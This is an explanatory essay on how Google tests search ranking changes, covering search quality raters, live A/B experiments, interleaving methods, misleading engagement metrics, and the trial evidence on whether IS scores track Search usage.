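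The document does not show that Google's lead over Bing was false, and it is unclear how much the problem matters for Google's claim to be better. Fox measured the lead at 3.9 IS points in March 2022, almost two years after the document. Under cross-examination in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Oard said he did not know whether Google had fixed the problem by then and had not calculated its effect on the 3.9 points. Google's lawyer pointed out that Fox had reported that Google's earlier problems with crawling Bing's pages were resolved, but Oard recalled that Fox meant a different problem.

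Two versions of Google's own results are easier to compare fairly, because the same system can produce both pages for the same place at the same moment. Still, if an engineer's test version fails to load a map, raters will mark it down for a fault that users would never see. The rater's computer can also alter the page. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*, notes that since January 2025 Google has told raters to turn off ad blockers. A rater who leaves one on might give a high rating to a page that most people would see full of advertisements.

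### Who the raters are

According to Google's overview, about 7,000 of the roughly 16,000 raters in 2023 were in North America, 4,000 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 4,000 in Asia and the Pacific, and 1,000 in Latin America. They spoke more than 80 languages, so if each rater works in only one, the average is at most about 200 raters per language, and the smaller languages must have far fewer. In those languages, a habit shared by a few dozen people could affect every experiment.

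Outside companies employ the raters. The most detailed first-hand account is Shepard's *I Secretly Worked As A Google Search Quality Rater (You Can Too)*. Shepard's main job is helping businesses rank higher in Google, and he applied partly to see whether he would be accepted. He names Appen, Lionbridge and Teemwork.ai among the companies that have hired raters. The work was part-time and paid about $15 an hour in the United States, with almost no benefits. Applicants needed a high school education, suitable language skills and a computer.

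They also had to pass a series of tests on the rater guidelines. Shepard first took them without studying and failed. He then spent about two weeks, on and off, studying for the tests and passing them. He says many applicants never pass. His own background shows why raters need training. He writes that people in his trade may see headings full of search terms and think a page could rank highly, while an ordinary visitor sees a mediocre page covered in spammy advertisements.

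The training should make raters more consistent, but it also makes them less like the public, since hardly anyone who uses Google has spent two weeks learning how to judge a web page. A trained rater may notice that an author lacks expertise when most searchers would not. Google wants raters to notice this when they rate Page Quality, because it is trying to protect people from pages they might wrongly trust. Their training is less clearly an advantage when they are judging which of two pages a typical person would prefer.

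At $15 an hour, the 75 hours of rating in the invented experiment above would cost $1,125 in wages. Running 125,000 such experiments, roughly Google's total for 2023, would cost about $140 million, and doing the same for every search quality test that year would cost about $800 million more. Wages differ between countries and the size of the experiment is a guess, but costs on this scale may explain why even Google limits these comparisons. The pay may also affect the quality of the judgments. Google's staff worried in 2019 that raters have only a few minutes to understand a topic, and a part-time contractor on this wage has little reason to spend unpaid time on a difficult one.

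Shepard lost the job when Google ended its contract with Appen. He adds that, to his knowledge, no raters now work in North America, and that many people blame unionisation and Google's reluctance to pay higher wages. If he is right, Google has lost the region that supplied more than two-fifths of its raters in 2023. His claim is hard to reconcile with Google's requirement that raters be very familiar with the place they represent, because American searches still need raters. He may not know of the other contractors. Google has not published newer regional figures, and Rijo was still using the 2023 figures in October 2026.

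Replacing the raters distorts a side-by-side experiment less than it distorts a score based on archived ratings. In a side-by-side experiment, the same people judge both versions at about the same time, so strict raters are strict with both. A score based on archived ratings may compare a page rated last year with one that stricter raters judged this year.

### When raters disagree

Google has not published how often its raters agree. The tests should remove people who don't understand the definitions, and Google combines many judgments so that no single rater decides the outcome. This can work well even when raters often disagree. Suppose one page is truly better and each rater has a 65% chance of choosing it. Two raters will agree only 54.5% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. A majority of three raters will be right 72% of the time and a majority of five 76%. Over several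 hundred queries, the better version will almost certainly be chosen more often.

This calculation assumes that raters make mistakes independently. If most of them undervalue recent pages, as Google's staff suspected, they will agree more often because they make the same mistake. High agreement would therefore suggest that the guidelines are clear, but it would not prove that users want what the raters chose.

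Some disagreements also contain information that a majority vote discards. If ten raters compare a page about the planet Mercury with a page about the metal, five may prefer each. The total is a tie, the same as if all ten had seen no difference. But when raters are split this way, either page alone would disappoint half of the searchers, so the engineer should probably show results for both meanings. The engineer can tell the two cases apart only by reading the individual votes and the written reasons.

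## Experiments on live traffic

Unlike raters, users in a live experiment know what they wanted, so Google can learn things from them that it can't learn from raters, such as whether most people who type "Norton Pub" want the publisher or the pub. But Google doesn't ask these users whether they were satisfied, so it has to infer this from their clicks and queries, and it can be wrong even when the statistics are sound.

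### Splitting users at random

People have to be assigned at random to either get the change or be in the control group. A common method is to use a formula that scrambles an identifier stored in each person's browser into a number from 0 to 999. People with the number 0 get the change, and those with the number 1 are the control group. Each number covers 0.1% of people, which is the share Google usually starts with. People keep the same number when they return the next day, so they see the same version.

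The two groups then contain about the same share of heavy users, children and people with slow phones. If the groups behave differently by more than chance would explain, the change is the likely cause, unless the experiment has a fault. Engineers can look for faults with an A/A test, in which both groups get the same version. At the usual 5% threshold, about one A/A test in twenty should show a difference. If many more do, something is wrong with the way the system divides people or counts their clicks. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues at Microsoft call the A/A test their most useful tool for finding such problems. Their 2012 paper, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, examines puzzling results, many of them from Bing.

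Google says it examines a very long list of measures and gives four examples. All four are ambiguous.

| Measure | A good reason for a rise | A bad reason for a rise |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on results | People find more pages worth opening | The first page they open doesn't help |
| Number of queries | People bring more questions to Google | People have to reword searches that failed |
| Abandoned searches | The results page already contains the answer | People give up |
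| Time before a click | People have several good results to compare | Nothing looks right |

John Mueller, who answers website owners' questions for Google, said in a video session reported by Search Engine Roundtable that Google generally does not test changes on particular sites. The web changes all the time, and a fixed set of sites would skew the results, so Google prefers what he called "1% launches" across nearly all users. Olivier also puts the usual share of traffic at under 1%. Microsoft's Bing (2013) wrote on its blog that it follows a small experiment with one on about 10% of users, which makes sense because Bing has far fewer users than Google.

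### Hundreds of experiments at once

If each of Google's 16,871 live experiments in 2023 lasted two weeks, about 650 were running at any time. If each one needed 0.1% of users for the change and another 0.1% for the control, and nobody could be in two experiments at once, Google would have needed 129% of its users.

*Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Tang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2010) describes how Google can include one person in several experiments at once. Engineers divide the search engine's settings into layers, and a person can be in only one experiment per layer. Experiments that would clash, such as one that moves the map to the top of the page and one that removes it, go into the same layer. An experiment on how much freshness counts and another on the colour of links can go into different layers.

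The system scrambles people's identifiers differently for each layer, so being in the freshness experiment doesn't make anyone more or less likely to be in the colour experiment. Both freshness groups contain about the same share of people who see the new colour, so the comparison between them stays fair.

This arrangement can miss problems that arise only when two changes are combined. If each change is on for 0.1% of users, only one user in a million gets both, too few to affect the results of either experiment. The problem would become visible only after at least one of the changes had launched.

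Reusing the same people causes another problem, because an earlier experiment can affect how they behave in a later one. Kohavi and colleagues described a system, which they said Google and Yahoo also used, that kept groups of users together from one experiment to the next. The groups in one 47-day experiment at Bing kept behaving differently until about the third week after it ended. In another case, a bug gave some users a very bad experience, and three months later they still hadn't fully returned to their old habits. Any new experiment on those groups would have started with a difference unrelated to the change being tested.

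The remedy is to reshuffle people for every experiment. Before the experiment starts, engineers can also compare how people in the new groups behaved over the previous few days, and shuffle again if the groups already differ. This check takes no extra time because Bing has already recorded the behaviour.

### How many searches a test needs

Some measures are a simple yes or no for each search, such as whether the person abandoned it. For these, the number of searches needed in each group is roughly:

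*n* ≈ 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *δ*²

Here *p* is the usual share of abandoned searches and *δ* is the smallest change worth detecting. The 16 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a change of that size at the 5% threshold. Suppose people abandon 30% of searches and Google wants to notice a change of 0.15 percentage points:

16 × 0.30 × 0.70 / 0.0015² ≈ 1.5 million searches

To detect a change half that size, each group needs four times as many, or about 6 million.

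The formula assumes that searches are independent, but one person's searches tend to be alike. For example, some people habitually read the answer on the results page and leave. If each person makes 20 searches during the experiment and the correlation between those searches is 0.1, the experiment needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many searches, or about 4.3 million per group.

Google said in March 2025 that it handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 14 billion a day. A group that receives 0.1% of those searches gets about 14 million a day and reaches 4.3 million in under eight hours. Google therefore has plenty of traffic to test a change that affects every search.

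Most ranking changes affect far fewer searches. Suppose a change alters the results for one query in a hundred and changes the abandonment rate on those queries by 0.15 percentage points. Averaged over all searches, the effect is a hundred times smaller, and detecting it takes ten thousand times as much data. Google would do much better to count only the affected searches, though it would then have to work out which searches the change would have altered in the control group too. People seldom make two such searches in a short period, so 1.5 million of them should be enough. A group of 0.1% would take about 11 days to collect them, and a group of 1% about one day. Georg Buscher, who works on measurement at Bing and previously did so at Facebook, recommends the same approach in *Running IR Experiments with Real Users*, noting that counting only people who encountered a change can drastically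 improve the chance of detecting its effect.

Running an experiment for longer does little to make some measures more precise. One example is the number of sessions per user, where a session is a burst of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. A longer experiment includes more people, which should make the estimate more precise, but the gap in session counts between frequent and infrequent searchers also widens, which makes it less precise. At Bing, the two effects almost cancelled out over 31 days. A more precise estimate therefore requires including more people each day.

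### Interleaving

Interleaving needs much less traffic because everyone in the experiment sees results from both versions. Suppose someone searches for "fix bicycle puncture" and the two versions rank pages like this:

| Position | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Video | Bike shop's guide |
| 2 | Bike shop's guide | Cycling charity's guide |
| 3 | Forum thread | Video |
| 4 | Encyclopedia entry | Magazine article |

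The team-draft method mixes the two lists the way two captains pick teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which version goes first. Each version then adds its highest-ranked page that isn't already on the mixed list.

1. The new version wins the first toss and adds the bike shop's guide. The current version adds the video.
2. The current version wins the second toss. Its next page would be the bike shop's guide, which is already on the list, so it adds the forum thread. The new version adds the cycling charity's guide.

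The user sees four ordinary results: the shop's guide, the video, the forum thread and the charity's guide. If the user clicks only the charity's guide, the new version wins this search. If the user also clicks the video, the search is a tie. The coin tosses give both versions an equal chance of the better position in each round, so random clicking would favour neither over many searches. Engineers can then count wins and apply the same sign test as in a side-by-side experiment.

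Some of Google's live experiments, including the NavBoost test, also mix results. Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that users see only the combined list and that Google has "a particular technique" for deciding which side is better, but he did not describe the technique.

Interleaving needs less traffic than an experiment with separate groups for two reasons. First, much of the noise between separate groups comes from differences between people, and interleaving removes it by comparing both versions on the same person and the same search. Second, interleaving makes people choose between the two versions' results. If both versions put a decent page first, most people in either separate group will click it, and the click rates will hardly differ. In a mixed list, the better page takes clicks that the other would have received on its own. *Theoretical Analysis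 on the Efficiency of Interleaved Comparisons* (2023) shows mathematically that interleaving makes fewer errors than separate groups when people stop looking once they have found something relevant, as searchers often do.

For example, if the new version wins 51% of the searches that have a winner, the sign test needs about 19,600 such searches to have an 80% chance of detecting this preference. That is far fewer than the three million searches in the earlier example with two groups, although a 51% win rate does not convert neatly into a change in abandonment.

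Online shops have published the clearest measurements of how much more sensitive interleaving is than an experiment with separate groups. Bi, Castells and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Balanced Interleaving at Amazon Search*, found it 60 times as sensitive across ten experiments. Amazon has since used it widely, and *Interleaved Online Testing in Large Scale Systems* reports on 75 large experiments. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking*, found it about 50 times as sensitive at Airbnb. To test the method, they built a deliberately bad ranking that moved a random listing to the top. An experiment with separate groups took weeks to show that this reduced bookings, while interleaving showed it with one day of data from a fraction of the traffic.

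These figures are based on purchases and bookings, which are rare. Google can count clicks, which are common, so its gain from interleaving may differ. Interleaving began in web search, and *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search Evaluation* (Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues, 2012) tested it on data from commercial search engines.

Airbnb compared 29 rankings that it had tested both with interleaving and in full experiments with separate groups. The two methods pointed in the same direction 82% of the time, and the correlation between their estimates was 0.6. Some disagreement is inevitable, because when a change has almost no effect, chance decides which direction either method shows. Airbnb uses interleaving to choose which changes deserve a full experiment, but not to replace that experiment, which seems wise given these figures.

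The rule for awarding credit also has to be fair. In a simpler method called balanced interleaving, the version that ranked a page higher can receive the credit for a click on it. Suppose the current version lists pages P, Q, R and S, and the new one inserts page X to give P, X, Q and R. Both rank P first, so a click on P earns neither version credit. The new version can earn credit only for X, while the current version can earn it for Q, R and S. Random clicks would therefore give the current version three times as much credit on average. Amazon found that this method picked the wrong winner in three of its ten experiments. Bi and colleagues corrected the bias by dividing each version's credit by its share of the positions where a click could earn credit. In this example, that share is three-quarters for the current version and one-quarter for the new one.

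### What a mixed list cannot measure

An interleaving experiment mixes results from the old and new versions on the same page, so it can't show whether people who saw only the new version would abandon fewer searches or return to Google more often.

Mixing also destroys any quality that belongs to the whole page. A version that offers five different turkey recipes loses its variety when another version's near-duplicates fill half the list. At Airbnb, the search results determine what appears on a map, so a mixed list could disrupt the map too.

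Zhang and colleagues report one case in which interleaving produced a clearly misleading result. Airbnb had built a ranking that moved some listings to serve a second aim while trying to keep bookings level. People who saw only this ranking booked about as often as before. When Airbnb interleaved the two rankings, people preferred the old ranking's listings, which looked more attractive next to the new ranking's, so the new ranking appeared to do serious harm. A search engine could have the same problem when a change replaces tempting pages with more reliable ones.

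Airbnb developed a second method that avoids mixing. Each user sees the results of only one version, but the system also computes what the other would have shown. If someone books the listing in second place and the other version would have put it ninth, the booking counts in favour of the version the person saw. Airbnb's main measure of this kind needed about a fifteenth of the traffic of an ordinary experiment, and its correlation with ordinary results was 0.65 over 30 experiments. The method can go wrong when both versions use a person's recent clicks and one uses them much better, because that version then benefits from clicks on the other version's results.

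### When worse results look better

A bug in one of Bing's experiments gave users very poor search results. According to Kohavi and colleagues, distinct queries per person rose by more than 10%, and revenue per person rose by more than 30%. Microsoft's executives judged Bing's progress by its share of all searches and its revenue, so the bug looked like a large improvement by those standards.

The statistics were sound. People searched more because their first attempts failed, and they clicked more advertisements because these had become more useful than the results around them. The bug would eventually have driven people to other search engines if it had stayed in place, but an experiment lasting a few weeks could easily be too short to detect that.

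Kohavi and colleagues explained the problem by splitting the monthly number of queries into three parts:

queries = users × (sessions ÷ users) × (queries ÷ sessions)

The experiment's design fixes the number of users. More sessions per user is a good sign, since satisfied people come back, but more queries per session is usually a bad sign, because people are taking longer to find what they need. Suppose a person has 10 sessions a month with 2 queries in each, or 20 queries a month. If a bug raises the average to 2.2 queries per session, the total rises to 22. If the person later gets annoyed and has only 8 sessions a month, the total falls to 17.6.

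Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its criterion for judging experiments. Queries per session should fall, but only if people complete their tasks, because people who give up also make fewer queries. *Introduction and Motivation*, a chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on experiments, says Bing also considers revenue but weighs it against measures of users' experience, because revenue alone would reward covering the site with advertisements.

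Google says it checks whether "engagement with the new feature is positive", a test that the Bing bug could have passed. Its reviewers presumably don't rely on this test alone, but Google has not published how it weighs its measures. A rater would have marked down those Bing pages immediately, which is a good reason to use both raters and live experiments.

Sessions per user is hard to measure precisely, which seriously weakens it as a safeguard. Buscher describes three experiments that each look successful because they raise the click rate without visibly reducing how many people use the product each day. Together, however, the three changes clearly reduce daily use. If each change reduces daily use by 0.1% and no single experiment can detect a loss smaller than 0.3%, ten such changes could reduce it by 1% without any experiment detecting the loss. Buscher suggests keeping a holdout, a group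 of users who get none of the changes for a long period, and comparing them with everyone else to measure the combined effect.

Sometimes an experiment records more clicks even though users' behaviour hasn't changed. Microsoft once added code that ran whenever someone clicked a search result, and recorded clicks rose even though the code slowed people down slightly. Many browsers cancel the message that reports a click if the next page loads too quickly, and in Safari more than half of these messages sometimes went missing. The delay gave more of them time to arrive. Internet Explorer did not cancel the messages, so engineers could recognise the fault when recorded clicks rose in every other browser.

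### Early results and long lists of measures

People often try something because it is new. When Microsoft made the Hotmail link on its MSN home page open in a separate window, users seem to have been surprised and clicked it several times. This novelty effect fades, so a short experiment can exaggerate a benefit. A short experiment can also understate a benefit, because regular users may be slow with a new layout until they get used to it.

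Engineers who want a change to succeed can easily mistake random variation for users learning to like it. Kohavi and colleagues show the first four days of an experiment in which a measure starts well below zero and climbs steadily, as if users were adapting to the change. It was an A/A test, in which both groups see the same version, so the true effect was zero. Early estimates vary widely because they come from few people, then move towards the true value as more people are counted. In a 21-day experiment on a change with no effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the range that would count as normal at the end. Kohavi and colleagues could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction because users had adapted.

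Engineers normally run an experiment for whole weeks, because people search differently at weekends. They also fix the length in advance, because an engineer who checks the results ten times and stops at the first significant difference will see a false one about 19% of the time instead of 5%. If users might be reacting to a change just because it is new, engineers can extend the experiment, leave out the first week or look only at new users, who have no habits from the old version.

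A long list of measures creates the same kind of risk. If a change has no effect and Google examines 40 independent measures at the 5% threshold, about two will appear to move, and there is an 87% chance that at least one will. Buscher warns against treating the favourable ones as real and dismissing the rest as noise. He advises teams to write down beforehand which measures should improve and which must not get worse. Teams that have tried many variants should test the winner again, for the same reason as in tests on a query sample.

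When few ideas work, false successes make up a larger share of the apparent successes. Kohavi and colleagues quote the writer Jim Manzi, who reported that Google ran about 12,000 randomised experiments in 2009 and that about 10% led to business changes. Suppose 100 of 1,000 ideas are real improvements. Experiments with an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement will find about 80 of them. At the 5% threshold, about 22 of the 900 useless ideas will also look like improvements, since half of the false differences are in the favourable direction. More than a fifth of the apparent successes would be false. Repeating each successful experiment would remove nearly all the false ones.

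Buscher also advises being suspicious of any surprisingly large effect. In one example, each group had its own store of recently computed results. One group was smaller than the others, so its store filled more slowly, and that alone made one of its measures 10% worse.

### Why live tests need more approval

A live experiment may give worse results to someone who is looking up a medicine or a train home, whereas raters are paid to judge results they don't depend on. At 14 billion searches a day, a two-week experiment on 0.1% of users covers nearly 200 million searches. The harm can also outlast the experiment, as it did for the Bing users who still hadn't fully recovered after three months. The new code also has to be fast and reliable enough for the public, and it handles real people's queries, which raises privacy questions. These risks make it reasonable for Google to ask for more approval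 for a live experiment than for a test on a query sample.

Starting with 0.1% of users limits the harm a bad change can do. Interleaving limits it further because it needs fewer users for less time, and about half of the results they see come from the current version.

Google tells the public in general terms that it runs live experiments, but it doesn't mention notifying the people in a particular experiment or letting them decline. With interleaving, users are unlikely to notice on their own, because the mixed list looks like any other page of results. Google has a practical reason not to tell them, since people who knew they were testing a new version might click around out of curiosity. Raters, by contrast, apply for the work, know they are judging results and are paid.

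## Where raters and live users disagree

At the trial, Google's lawyer asked Nayak why Google runs so many rater tests when it has live traffic. Nayak answered that live experiments can be "extremely misleading", particularly about page quality. He said quality is "a little anticorrelated with clicks", so live experiments tend to come out slightly worse when Google improves the quality of the pages it shows.

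His example was clickbait, a weak page with a headline that people find hard to resist. He said that if Google simply followed its live experiments, it would probably promote clickbait. If Google moves such a page down, people may still go looking for it, and the experiment then counts the change as a loss.

### Why better pages can get fewer clicks

In an invented example, people search for "how to fall asleep faster" 1,000 times. The current ranking puts a clickbait article first and a sleep clinic's guide fourth, and the new ranking swaps them. Of the people who open the article, 10% get useful advice, compared with 80% of those who open the guide.

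| | Current ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the clickbait article | 400 | 200 |
| Clicks on the clinic's guide | 100 | 250 |
| Total clicks on the two pages | 500 | 450 |
| Average position of those clicks | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| People who get useful advice | 120 | 220 |

The number of people who get useful advice rises by more than 80%, even though clicks fall by 10% and people click further down the page, which normally means that a search engine has ranked the page they want too low.

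Google could correct some of this by using its records of whether people return to the results after a click, and how quickly. Someone who opens the article and comes back after five seconds was probably disappointed. But this only catches pages that disappoint people. A person might spend ten minutes on a well-written article recommending a useless sleeping remedy and leave satisfied. A rater who follows the guidelines would check who wrote the article and give it a low Page Quality rating.

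Nayak said that the conflict arises "on the margins" and that he thinks page quality is good in the long term. He did not explain why the margins should be different, but part of the reason may be how pages reach the top. Suppose every page is scored out of 10 for quality and out of 10 for how tempting it is to click, and needs a total of 12 to appear among the first results. A page that scores 9 for quality needs only 3 for temptation, while a page that scores 4 needs 8. The low-quality pages that appear there are therefore very tempting, even if quality and temptation are unrelated across the web. Google's ranking rewards both, because NavBoost uses past clicks. When Google replaces one of these low-quality pages with a better one, it is likely to lose clicks.

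For this reason, Google does not use live experiments as its main measure. Nayak said it relies on raters and their guidelines for a clear sense of "what we think great search is". This choice is partly about values. Someone who clicks on a silly headline may want to read something silly, and data can't settle whether Google should give people what they choose or what is good by its guidelines.

Nayak was Google's witness, so he had a reason to play down clicks, and he gave no figure for the anticorrelation. His account is still plausible. Something similar happened at Airbnb, where tempting listings from the old ranking made a new ranking look much worse than it was.

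### When raters make the same mistake

Sometimes the raters are wrong. Paul Haahr, a Google ranking engineer, gave an example in a March 2016 talk at SMX West, a conference for search marketers. He later made his slides private, so the details come from people who took notes.

According to Bruce Clay's *How Google Works*, a marketing agency's notes on the talk, Haahr used the query "texas farm fertilizer" to illustrate bad ratings. The results included a map to the manufacturer's headquarters. Hardly anyone who types this query wants to go there, so a rater who says that the map "Highly Meets" the searcher's needs has made a mistake. Many raters might make the same mistake, because a map is a good answer to many queries that name a place.

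The notes differ on how Google found the problem. Bruce Clay credits live experiments with showing that people don't want such a map. Collins, who wrote up the Q&A after the talk for a link-building company, reports that Google's summary of the experiment classed the map as a win and that Haahr said he caught the error himself. Both accounts could be true if poor live results led Haahr to look more closely. But if he came across the map by chance, the live experiment deserves less credit, and similar mistakes may have gone unnoticed.

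Haahr could check the map because Google keeps the results for every query in an experiment. According to Search Engine Roundtable, he said that engineers can look at the individual ratings behind a good overall result, and that they sometimes reconsider a launch because the raters were not quite right. Correcting one rating is not enough if raters generally like maps too much, because every change that shows more maps will score too high. Google can add an example to the rater guidelines to correct the habit, but it would also have to replace the map ratings already in its archive.

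### When raters answer the wrong question

In Haahr's second case, Google's relevance scores would have been misleading even if raters did their job well. Between 2009 and 2011, many people complained about low-quality pages in the results, yet Google's relevance measures kept rising. The cause was content farms, sites that publish huge numbers of cheap articles on whatever people search for. An article called "How to boil an egg" is highly relevant to a search for those words, even if its author knows nothing about cooking. According to Bruce Clay's notes, Google concluded that it was not measuring what it needed to, and developed a measure of quality separate from relevance.

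The notes do not include the results of live experiments from those years. The experiments may not have helped much, since a title that matches the query exactly also attracts clicks. The warning came from complaints, which are not a reliable measure either. Ryan Moulton, who has worked on Google's ranking for more than 18 years, wrote in May 2025 that people have been saying for 20 years that Google is getting worse. In posts collected by Search Engine Roundtable, he attributes this mostly to rising expectations, but accepts that individual complaints contain substantial truth. When people complain every year, it is hard to tell from their complaints when search has actually got worse.

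Tracking page quality separately from relevance is useful because a rise in relevance can otherwise hide a fall in quality. It also let Google notice that page quality and clicks tend to move in opposite directions.

### Does a higher score mean that people use Search more?

Google's search staff long believed that raising the IS score made Search more helpful. Nayak called this belief "almost an article of faith" and said Google eventually decided to test it. The company used growth in Search usage as a proxy for helpfulness, on the theory that people who find Search helpful will use it more often and for more tasks. The results are in a slide deck that became trial exhibit UPX1082.

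Judge Amit Mehta's opinion of August 2024 describes the main experiment. In 2020, Google made its results worse for about three months, degrading large parts of the ranking system, such as NavBoost and the handling of synonyms, to test a fall of one IS point. Nayak told the court that the studies seemed to show a linear relationship between the IS score and growth, so a change of half a point would have about half the effect. Google's data scientists warned that the relationship might not be linear outside the range they had tested. If Search became much worse, for example, Google might lose far more traffic than a linear relationship would predict.

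Nayak found the result remarkable because Google does not tell users when it changes the ranking. He said users notice better results "subliminally" and search more. Google's lawyers removed the size of the effect on usage from the public version.

This is some of the best evidence that the IS score measures something real, because Google calculates usage without raters. It also suggests that raters and users broadly agree about large differences. Google builds NavBoost from clicks, yet degrading it contributed to a fall in the IS score, which comes from ratings. But some of this agreement is built in, since Google chooses NavBoost's settings to get high IS scores, as Oard pointed out.

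The study does not show that the IS score is accurate for small or unusual changes. Google degraded systems already known to be useful, so it is not surprising that people then used Search less. A typical proposal is much smaller and might improve one thing while making another worse. On the same morning in court, Nayak said that people use Search more when the IS score rises, and that live experiment results get worse when page quality, which is part of that score, improves. These statements can both be true if relevance accounts for most of the link between the score and usage, or if higher-quality pages get fewer clicks at first but bring people back later. The public part of the study doesn't show which explanation is right.

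Usage also responds too weakly for Google to judge most changes by it one at a time. According to the opinion, a fall of one IS point went with a decline of 0.66% to 0.99% in search revenue. If usage responds about as strongly, the invented ranking change that raised the IS score by 0.06 points would increase usage by around 0.05%. An experiment that can only detect a difference of 0.3% would need about 36 times as many users to detect this one. Google therefore has to judge most changes by measures that respond sooner, such as ratings and clicks, and trust that usage will follow.

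Nayak told the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia that the IS score was "well correlated with helpfulness", but he did not give a figure. As a rough guide, Airbnb's two kinds of live test had a correlation of only 0.6 with each other, although both measured the behaviour of real customers. Raters are not the customers, so their scores would probably match live results less closely than that for changes of similar size.

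### One study, two readings

Mehta drew a very different lesson from the same study. His opinion cites the same exhibit, UPX1082, and quotes Nayak's warning about its range. Mehta found that Google could make Search significantly worse without losing significant revenue. He treated this as direct evidence of monopoly power, because a company with strong competitors would expect to lose customers if its product got worse.

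In his legal analysis, Mehta went further and wrote that Google would not lose search revenue. By his own figures, however, the decline would cost Google between $660 million and $990 million for every $100 billion of search revenue.

Moulton, who says he set up the experiments, called the numbers big and objected to how the court used them. He said the ranking team had shown that its work was worth "a couple Wikipedias" and, separately, that it made people use Search much more. By his account, the government then divided one figure by the other to argue that ranking hardly mattered.

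He also explained that the comparison with Wikipedia was only meant to give a feel for the scale. As far as he knows, Google never ran an experiment that removed Wikipedia. The half point that Nayak attributed to Wikipedia is therefore a change in rater scores, and nobody has measured how much less people would search without it. Mehta described a one-point fall as equivalent to losing twice the information in Wikipedia, which makes the fall sound more dramatic than the ratings can support.

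Moulton's most technical objection is that noise in both measures makes the link look weaker than it is. The correlation that researchers observe is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂)

Here *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the shares of the variation in each measure that are real rather than noise. If half the variation in both IS changes and usage changes is noise, the two will show a correlation of only 0.5 even if they are perfectly related, and a line fitted through the results will have half its true slope. If the court's figures came from such a line, the real revenue loss could be 1.3% to 2%. But if Google measured the effect of a single one-point fall directly, noise would make the estimate less certain without making it too small. The public record does not establish which method Google used.

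Revenue is also a poor measure of how much people dislike worse results. As with the Bing bug, extra clicks on advertisements may have made up for some of the lost searches in Google's experiment. Moulton could not have checked this, because Google keeps revenue figures from its ranking engineers. According to Collins, Haahr said in 2016 that engineers like him are "explicitly told" not to think about the effect on revenue. UPX1082 contains revenue figures, so someone else at Google must have combined them with the experiment's results.

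The number of queries can mislead in the same way, as it did at Bing. In early 2019, when Google was worried about missing its revenue goals, Gomes, then head of Search, objected to using total queries as a target. In an email quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that his team was "getting too involved with ads for the good of the ...". Moulton said that people attempt fewer tasks when results get worse, and that Google tries to count extra searches for the same task as a negative. The number of tasks is a better measure of helpfulness than the number of queries, though Google has to guess where one task ends and the next begins.

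Even a perfect measure of usage would have missed some of the harm, because three months is a short time to change a habit, especially when Google is already the search engine on most people's phones. The experiment also could not show what would happen if everyone's results got worse at once. Newspapers would write about it, friends would recommend alternatives, and Apple might reconsider which search engine to put on the iPhone. Google would probably lose more than 1% from a lasting fall in quality, although nobody can say how much more.

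Nayak and Mehta were answering different questions. Nayak wanted to know whether the IS score and usage move together, and they did. Mehta wanted to know how much Google would lose by letting quality slip, and the short-term loss was small. Losing one IS point, about a quarter of Google's measured lead over Bing, changed revenue by less than 1%. A company that relied on revenue to detect bad updates could therefore make its product much worse before noticing.

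Google denies that its search quality has fallen. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Court Document Says Search Quality Continues To Improve* (2024) quotes the company's post-trial brief, which cites its yearly goals for the IS score. Setting these goals shows that Google is trying, but it is weak evidence that users are better off, because Google's relevance measures also rose every time a content farm published another well-targeted article.

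### When two measures are safer than one

Raters and live experiments make different mistakes, which is the case for using both. Raters often don't know what the searcher wanted, as in the fertilizer example. Searchers do know, but they can't tell before clicking whether a page is reliable. A bad change that fools one group may therefore do badly with the other.

The benefit can be large. Suppose Google considers 1,000 changes, of which 200 would help users and 800 would harm them. Each kind of test passes 80% of the good changes and 10% of the bad ones.

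| Rule for launching a change | Good changes launched | Bad changes launched | Share of launches that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| It passes one test, and there is no second test | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| It passes both tests, which make unrelated mistakes | 128 | 8 | 6% |
| It passes either test | 192 | 152 | 44% |
| It passes both tests, which share a blind spot | 128 | 42 | 25% |

If a change has to pass both tests and their mistakes are unrelated, 8 bad changes get through instead of 80. But Google also rejects 32 good changes that one test alone would have let through. This tradeoff is usually worth it, because an engineer can improve a rejected change and try again, whereas a bad launch affects everyone.

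In the third row, engineers can choose whichever test supports their change, and Google would launch nearly twice as many bad changes as it would with a single test. An engineer whose change loses with users can say that users like clickbait, and one whose change loses with raters can say that the raters misunderstood the query. These explanations are tempting because they are sometimes correct, so this can happen even if every engineer is honest.

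In the last row, 40 of the 800 bad changes have a fault that neither raters nor users can see, so they always pass both tests. Each test still passes 80 bad changes in total, so neither looks worse by itself. But 42 bad changes now pass both tests instead of 8, and 40 of those 42 have the hidden fault. More raters or users would not catch these 40, because they could not see the fault either.

The same is true if Google averages the two measures instead of requiring both to pass. If each has a typical error of *σ* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the typical error of the average is:

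*σ* × √((1 + *ρ*) / 2)

Averaging two measures reduces the error by 29% if their errors are unrelated, by 13% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, and not at all if the correlation is 1.

Raters and users probably miss some of the same problems. Both usually judge a page within minutes, before anyone finds out whether its advice works. A confident article by someone who sounds like a doctor can persuade either group, although raters are somewhat harder to fool because they are instructed in their guidelines to check the author's reputation. A ranking model trained on both clicks and ratings can also learn the mistakes both groups make, so passing both tests is weaker evidence for such a model than for a change an engineer designed by hand.

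Requiring both tests to pass causes another problem when one of them is wrong in a predictable way. Suppose 50 of the 200 good changes improve page quality at the expense of clicks, and all 50 fail the live experiment. If the other 150 behave as before, Google launches 96 good changes instead of 128. It would keep approving changes that attract clicks and rejecting those that replace clickbait with something better. To avoid this, Google has to let raters overrule users on some questions, and the people who settle these conflicts at the launch review need to know which questions those are.

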